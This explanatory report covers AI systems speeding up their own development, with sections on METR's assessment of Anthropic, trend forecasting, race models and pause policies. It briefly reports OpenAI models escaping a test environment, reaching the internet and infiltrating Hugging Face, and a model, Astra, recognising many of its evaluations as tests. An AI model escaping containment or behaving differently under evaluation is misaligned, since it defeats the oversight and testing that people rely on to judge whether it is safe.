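Anthropic's staff describe much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model in October rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they used Claude Mythos 5.

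METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into answering. It is also unclear how respondents understood the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, which is that the company would be just as happy to lose all its AI help if every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. An employee who finished a week's coding in an afternoon might honestly report a twelvefold gain but mean something much narrower.

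Even a real twelvefold gain would not make progress 12 times as fast, because research includes steps that AI does not speed up. Take an invented project that needs five weeks of staff work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, it shrinks to about three days of a seven-day week. The experiments still take five weeks, so the project goes from 10 weeks to about 5.4 and is only 1.8 times as fast. In general:

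speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that part is 12 times as fast | Limit, if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times as fast | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 |
| 75% | 3.2 times as fast | 4 |
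| 90% | 5.7 times as fast | 10 |

In the 50% case, increasing the gain on staff work from sixfold to twelvefold raises the overall speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.8. Staff could therefore report that their productivity had doubled in a few months while the company's pace of progress hardly changed. Researchers could use their spare time to run more projects at once, but only if the company had enough chips for the extra experiments.

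The formula also implies that if AI chose better experiments, so that researchers needed fewer of them, progress would speed up, because experiments were the step delaying everything else. METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress within 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

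Code output is a more objective measure than a poll, but it raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and said that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each new line were as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone would have more than doubled each researcher's effective output under standard economic models. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

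Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company could therefore have a twelvefold rating on a poll, an eightfold increase in code and a twofold increase in progress in the same year.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted material, as some did. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

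Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a real dilemma, since an account of how to double the pace of AI research would be valuable to any competitor. Secrecy also suits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public and would have commercial reasons to withhold the material even if it posed no risk.

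METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. There is some reason to trust that judgment. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Its conclusion was also unwelcome in one respect, since it contradicted the impression left by Anthropic's public report. But full access to the evidence would not have settled everything, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is best treated as informed opinion, which deserves less weight than a measurement others could repeat.

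Unreleased models also make it harder for outsiders to measure acceleration. Three of the models in METR's analysis, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's researchers could use such models for their own work before outsiders could test them. An observer who relies on public models therefore sees an acceleration later and sees less of it. If AI research speeds up further, the same delay of a few months will mean a larger gap in capability between public and unreleased models.

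### Anthropic's own answer

On the day METR published its report, McCandlish wrote that many of the report's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, had already compared the report with the policy. It looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

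At the same time, Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, this requires filing an S-1, a document that describes the company's business and its risks. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the October version that AI-assisted research could cause capabilities to advance faster than its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the S-1 as describing a business built around AI that improves AI, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". He also concludes that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, although its chief executive had called for a slower pace in September.

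Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had crossed its threshold, citing both what it expected from its next models and the pace of progress at the time. Whether the true figure is 1.7 or 2.1 therefore matters less for the policy, because a company can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. The filing does not confirm METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, since the policy only requires a large contribution to be plausible.

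Anthropic had not announced a specific response when Rodriguez wrote, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. Under its policy for AI of this kind, the company plans to complete ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, keep logs of all its critical development work, and use AI to search them for threats from people or AI systems. It also plans systematic checks of its models' behavior and a stronger internal team to look for ways around its safeguards. Once the threshold is crossed, any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions must undergo a full outside review. The reviewers must see almost everything, including material that is merely sensitive.

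None of this obliges Anthropic to stop, because its policy requires it to delay development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, but its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to one.

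## Why do many separate decisions add up to a steady trend?

Anthropic and its rivals each decide for themselves when to train, release or delay a model, and nobody coordinates them. Yet METR's first chart of time horizons, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Such steadiness is by itself poor evidence that AI will follow the same course whatever any one company does, though some observers take it as a sign of this. Their view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. But a total can be much smoother than its parts for several reasons, and some of them depend on people continuing to make the same choices.

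### Averaging many improvements

Suppose a year of progress is the sum of 100 independent improvements. Each adds 1 point on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 1 point. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 100, so the standard deviation of the total is √100, or 10 points. That is 10% of the expected total of 100. With just four such improvements, the standard deviation would be 2 points, or 50% of the expected total of 4.

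The total is steady only if the improvements are independent and similar in size. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because the improvements all needed the same chips, the total would vary by 33%. If a single improvement supplied half the total on average, the total would vary by about 50%, no matter how many small ones made up the rest.

Some improvements in AI training methods seem to help far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known innovations to measure how much compute each saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In their reconstruction of progress between 2012 and 2023, two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to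 the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data.

Two changes can still produce a smooth trend if their benefit grows with scale. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Because developers were increasing their compute roughly fourfold a year, the Transformer saved them more compute each year, which could look like a steady supply of new ideas. The 350-fold figure is shaky because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a modern model has.

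If this is right, the trend is steady mainly because compute has grown steadily. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but only about a third of the differences among all the models. The frontier comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute because it starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 months earlier. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the first and last frontier models in the comparison, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about fivefold a year for the largest models, or 25-fold over two years.

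### Substitution and shared targets

A trend can continue when one effort fails, as long as another succeeds. If three companies each have a 30% chance of failing to beat the best existing model in the next six months, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. That chance is much higher if the failures share a cause, such as a shortage of chips.

The chip industry once nearly fell behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. Mollick (2006) describes how most American manufacturers ran late with one generation of memory chips around 1980 because they were already trying out techniques for the next. In earlier years, that would have delayed the whole generation. But Japanese firms had upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of the Americans, so the industry kept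 up with the trend.

Chip makers also had a shared target in Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, based the first version on five data points in 1965 and predicted a doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. When Mollick measured memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the doubling time was about 26 months. The law is therefore known for its accuracy partly because it was revised.

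The steady pace of Moore's law also owes something to promotion. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates publicized the law and set up industry roadmaps because Intel could keep up the pace only if other firms developed the necessary materials and equipment in time. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers worked out the technical requirements for the next 15 years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the American roadmap from 1992 and its international successor from 1998 to 2016.

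Such a target can fulfill itself, because an equipment maker that finishes a year early may have no customers yet, and one that finishes a year late may have lost them to a rival. Not everyone thinks this explains Moore's law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes the chip executive Wally Rhines, who argues that the cost of an electronic switch has followed the same learning curve since the days of vacuum tubes, long before the roadmaps. Both could be partly true, with learning setting the rough pace and roadmaps keeping firms on the same schedule.

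AI companies may be starting to treat METR's chart as a target. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in the hope that the line will keep rising. But METR first published the chart in 2025, so its use as a target can't explain why the line was straight before then. The chart also doesn't specify what suppliers should build or by when.

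### Plotting only the records

METR and Epoch AI usually plot only models that beat every earlier one, so a line through them can flatten but never fall. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scored 137 on the ECI, 5 points below o1 from two months earlier, according to the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A chart of records therefore leaves it out. Moore's 1975 chart likewise has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to the possible limit.

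Leaving out the failures makes a trend look smoother, but it can't create a long, steady rise on its own. If the quality of new models were pure chance, the first 100 would set about five records on average, and the next 900 only about two more. According to Epoch AI's data, though, about a dozen models set a new ECI record between February 2024 and November 2025.

### The record of other technologies

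*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs. It used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, the study fitted the formulas to the earlier data and compared their forecasts with later costs. One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft.

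Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Even the cost of beer followed the exponential decline of Moore's law, though it fell much more slowly than the cost of computing. Brewers had no well-known target to meet, so a shared target can't be the general explanation for steady progress.

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time, while under Wright's law it depends on how much people produce, so they could speed it up or slow it down. Suppose production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Both laws then describe a fall of about 7% a year. If production then started doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 14% a year, but Moore's law would still predict 7%.

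Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law was right, because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' forecast errors were highly correlated. AI has the same problem, since compute and spending have both risen over time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such trends. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, costs go on falling at the usual rate from a worse starting point, and nothing pulls them back to the old line. For a forecast τ (tau) years ahead, based on m years of data:

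error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with the length of the forecast.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over 33 years of data, the logarithm of the price had changed by an average of −0.10 a year (the drift), with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.293, and the standard deviation is 0.54. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^−1, or 30 cents, and the 95% range is 10 to 87 cents. When Farmer and Lafond tested their method with about 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Their corrected formula widens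 the range for solar panels to between 7 cents and $1.26, which leaves a real chance of a price rise even after three decades of fairly steady progress.

The two sources of error are equal when τ equals m. When a trend is extended further than its own length, uncertainty about the slope is the larger source. An AI trend that starts in 2024 has less than three years of data, so a forecast for 2030 is well past that point. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs varied more in technologies that improved faster, and AI improves very fast.

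Their sample may make progress look more reliable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

### Would someone else have done it?

Cost curves can't show what would have happened if a particular inventor had done something else. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas addressed this question in 1922 by listing 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will probably take the next step. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that in many apparent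 exceptions, other researchers had given up when they saw that a rival had published.

Multiple discoveries don't prove that discoveries are inevitable, though. Suppose many people work on each of a large number of possible discoveries, and each person is unlikely to succeed, so that an average of one person makes each discovery. By chance alone, 37% of the discoveries would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. A historian who looked only at the discoveries that someone had made would find that 42% were multiples, even though everybody had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

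Economists who study path dependence argue that small early events can determine which technology wins. In 1985, Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typists learned it on early typewriters, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout stayed in use after the mechanical problems that had shaped it were gone. Critics have since questioned whether rival layouts were much better, so the world may have lost little by keeping QWERTY.

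In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of lock-in, each purchase of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Suppose half of all buyers think technology A is worth 10 points more than technology B, the other half think the reverse, and each purchase adds 1 point to a technology's value. If A happens to get more than 10 purchases ahead, even the people who prefer B will buy A, and B never recovers. A's market share then climbs smoothly, and a latecomer might assume that A was always going to win. A steady trend can therefore follow a start that could easily have gone the other way.

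### Which explanation fits AI?

AI progress fits parts of both accounts. The best ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Compute can't easily explain the change, because training compute was growing at much the same rate before and after. But the new method may not explain all of it either. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September, and several models without the technique already fit the faster trend.

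OpenAI's rivals soon released their own reasoning models, with DeepSeek and Google DeepMind doing so in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. These companies already knew that the idea worked, so this only resembles a multiple discovery. Their speed shows that OpenAI's lead was short, but not when anyone else would have tried the method without OpenAI's example.

A single company can also change how fast the total grows, even if its own growth rate stays constant. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, traced the signs of faster progress in spring 2026 largely to Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third,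 because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

Path dependence may matter more for which kind of AI people build. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers. They also warn that some methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests and help only at large scale. A better design could therefore go undiscovered because nobody gave it enough compute, much as buyers in Arthur's model abandon a technology that falls behind. The experiments suggest, however, that the LSTM was not a better design.

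The pace of AI progress probably depends most on compute. A few companies and their investors decide how much of it to buy, and they watch one another closely, so their decisions are far from independent. While they all keep spending more, the trend stays smooth. If they cut back together, few other decisions would offset the cuts, and Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress could slow significantly.

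## How much can one company, government or person change the trajectory?

If one company slows down, its rivals may carry on, follow its example or hire its staff. The company's counterfactual effect on the trajectory is the delay or change of direction that remains after everyone else has responded.

Suppose Company A is three months ahead of its nearest rival, B, and stops developing models for a year. If B carries on, it matches A's last model after three months and leads from then on, so A's pause delays the frontier by only three months. The table adds three other responses and counts progress in months at the usual pace.

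| What B does during the year | B's progress | Frontier after a year, compared with A's last model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 12 months | 9 months ahead | 3 months |
| Works at two-thirds speed, because it relied on A's discoveries | 8 months | 5 months ahead | 7 months |
| Stops for six months as well | 6 months | 3 months ahead | 9 months |
| Works 25% faster, because it attracts A's staff and customers | 15 months | 12 months ahead | none |

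The nine-month delay also requires every other company to be at least nine months behind A. A's managers have to guess which row applies, and even afterward nobody can observe what B would have done if A had carried on. Simultaneous discovery makes the seven-month delay less likely, since B may soon find A's ideas independently. Path dependence means even a short delay could matter if it changes which kind of AI people build.

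### Why careful companies might still race

A company that fears an accident may still neglect safety because it also fears losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

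Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon), raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when:

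s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams mean less safety because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks, while the gain from taking them stays the same. The table applies the model's formulas to the case where μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
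| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can then tell when caution could cost them the race. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by skimping on safety. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety too.

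Extra teams can make the race safer, however, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

These percentages illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. Real companies release one AI system after another, and an accident could lose them customers or bring in regulators long before any final prize. The model also covers only what companies know about capability. News that a rival is a week behind might make a company less careful, but proof that the rival has strong safeguards might make it more careful.

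Anthropic's founding strategy depends on companies also competing to be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, because rivals copy its safety methods. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for speed as well as safety, and that its own safety standard is still far too low. Amodei's recruiting story is decent evidence that companies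 copy one another, but it doesn't show that the copying reduces risk more than the acceleration increases it.

### Mistakes and harms that nobody chose

Things can go wrong even if no one is competing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose ten companies could each release a harmful model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one of the ten never made this mistake, the chance would fall only to 37%.

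In an early example from nuclear physics, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists in 1939 to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium atoms released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements anyway, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about uranium.

One remedy is to act only if most of the group agrees. In the example with ten companies, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about 3 in a million. But that figure depends heavily on the companies making their mistakes independently, and companies that rely on similar tests would tend to be wrong together. Requiring agreement can also silence the one person who has noticed a real danger.

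Other harms can occur without anyone misjudging anything. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that debates about AI risk concentrate on misuse and accidents, and therefore on the person or system that acted last before the harm. They proposed also looking at structural risk, or how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. For example, if AI made it easier to locate nuclear missiles, a country that feared losing its missiles might prepare to launch them sooner. A crisis would then be more dangerous even if every computer worked as designed and no one wanted a war.

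*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. If AI takes over those roles, employers that automate departments may each be acting sensibly, but together they weaken institutions' reasons to serve people.

A common reply is that people would still vote and own companies, could ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would have years to notice the change and organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues think those defenses would weaken too, since political influence tends to follow economic power. Their argument is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost. If it is right, one company that refuses to automate changes very little, because its competitors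 can undercut it, while a law that applies to all of them could change much more.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to slow or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others kept going without strong protections. In one example, a pause would gain three months, after which a less careful company would lead.

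The new version still calls for a risk report every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety plans. Anthropic calls the items on the roadmap public goals, not commitments, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. thezvi argues that the old policy was valuable because it required Anthropic to act or openly admit that it had not. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to make a strong argument that its risks are under control, but it decides for itself whether it is strong enough. Amodei later defended the change as necessary flexibility, in a public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin.

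Anthropic's reasoning holds for a pause that nobody follows. But a promise to pause can influence rivals before anyone has to keep it, by assuring them that if they hold back, Anthropic will too. OpenAI added the opposite kind of clause to its framework in 2025. It may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). If every company ties its caution to that of its rivals, all of them may stay careful, but a single careless release could lower everyone's standards.

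Both companies have still held back. Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, while selected partners used them to find and fix security flaws. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting, according to thezvi, who reproduces his reply to Calvin. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that outside testers then told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognized about half of its tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

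### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

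He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could have learned little about safety from the models of the time. Current models, he wrote, could teach them a great deal, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
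- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would help outsiders verify a later agreement but would not directly slow anyone down. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that the evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops.

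Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

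The proposed AI slowdown needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but neither supported it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and to keep China from catching up, partly through controls on chip exports. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with a recent mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Restricting the laggard's chips doesn't change that outcome, but making the laggard more afraid of catastrophe does. The article also doubts that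 anyone could verify a limit on self-improvement. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Similarly, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

Some critics wanted Amodei to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that after Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for such a ban. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

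By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators access, but thezvi reports that it was not fully equivalent to an employee's, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as the company used to make in twelve weeks. But if a rival is two weeks behind and carries on, progress at the frontier is delayed by only about two weeks.

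### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The text, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to these measures whether or not a law requires them.

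Nobody can enforce the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of that month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

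The accord could affect how companies develop AI, but it doesn't call for slower development or limit its pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gives outside evaluators a role, as Amodei had proposed, and the companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

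The US government can compel companies to act. One Friday in June 2026 it imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline within hours, and they were still offline a week later. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, officials objected because users could get Fable to find security flaws by asking it to fix a piece of code. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the same flaws and remained available, so the order probably did little to reduce the risk of hacking. A rule for every company in the country would have a larger effect, limited mainly by how far behind foreign developers are.

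### Can one employee make a difference?

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do a person's work if they left or refused to do it. If progress depended only on researchers' labor, a company that lost one of its 1,000 equally productive researchers would fall behind by about nine hours a year, or less if it hired a replacement. The few people with rare skills matter more, as does anyone who would do a job very differently from their successor. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, described the dilemma of colleagues who feel trapped in a race. They may take part in enormous harm by staying, but less conscientious people may replace them if they quit.

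Employees are harder to replace when they act together. In July 2026, 1,224 staff at frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to stop work themselves. Many of them may have wanted a slowdown that they couldn't start alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same way, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

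Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned four days before Amodei's September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post reached far more people than earlier warnings had. In the podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun considered how much of that week depended on chance. Sun pointed out that public anger about data centers had been growing all summer and that the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed people. The employees' letter was six weeks old by then, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Coxon probably made the public argument happen sooner and made it more intense, but he is less likely to have caused Amodei's call.

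Szilard may have had a larger effect in 1940, when he pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German program. If it did, Szilard's influence came from helping to keep secret a result that the Germans did not soon find for themselves.

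### Small chances of large effects

Some people argue that even a tiny chance of changing the outcome justifies the effort, because so many lives are at stake. If someone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about a law that lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected benefit is 800 lives (8 billion × 0.01 ÷ 100,000), which few careers can match.

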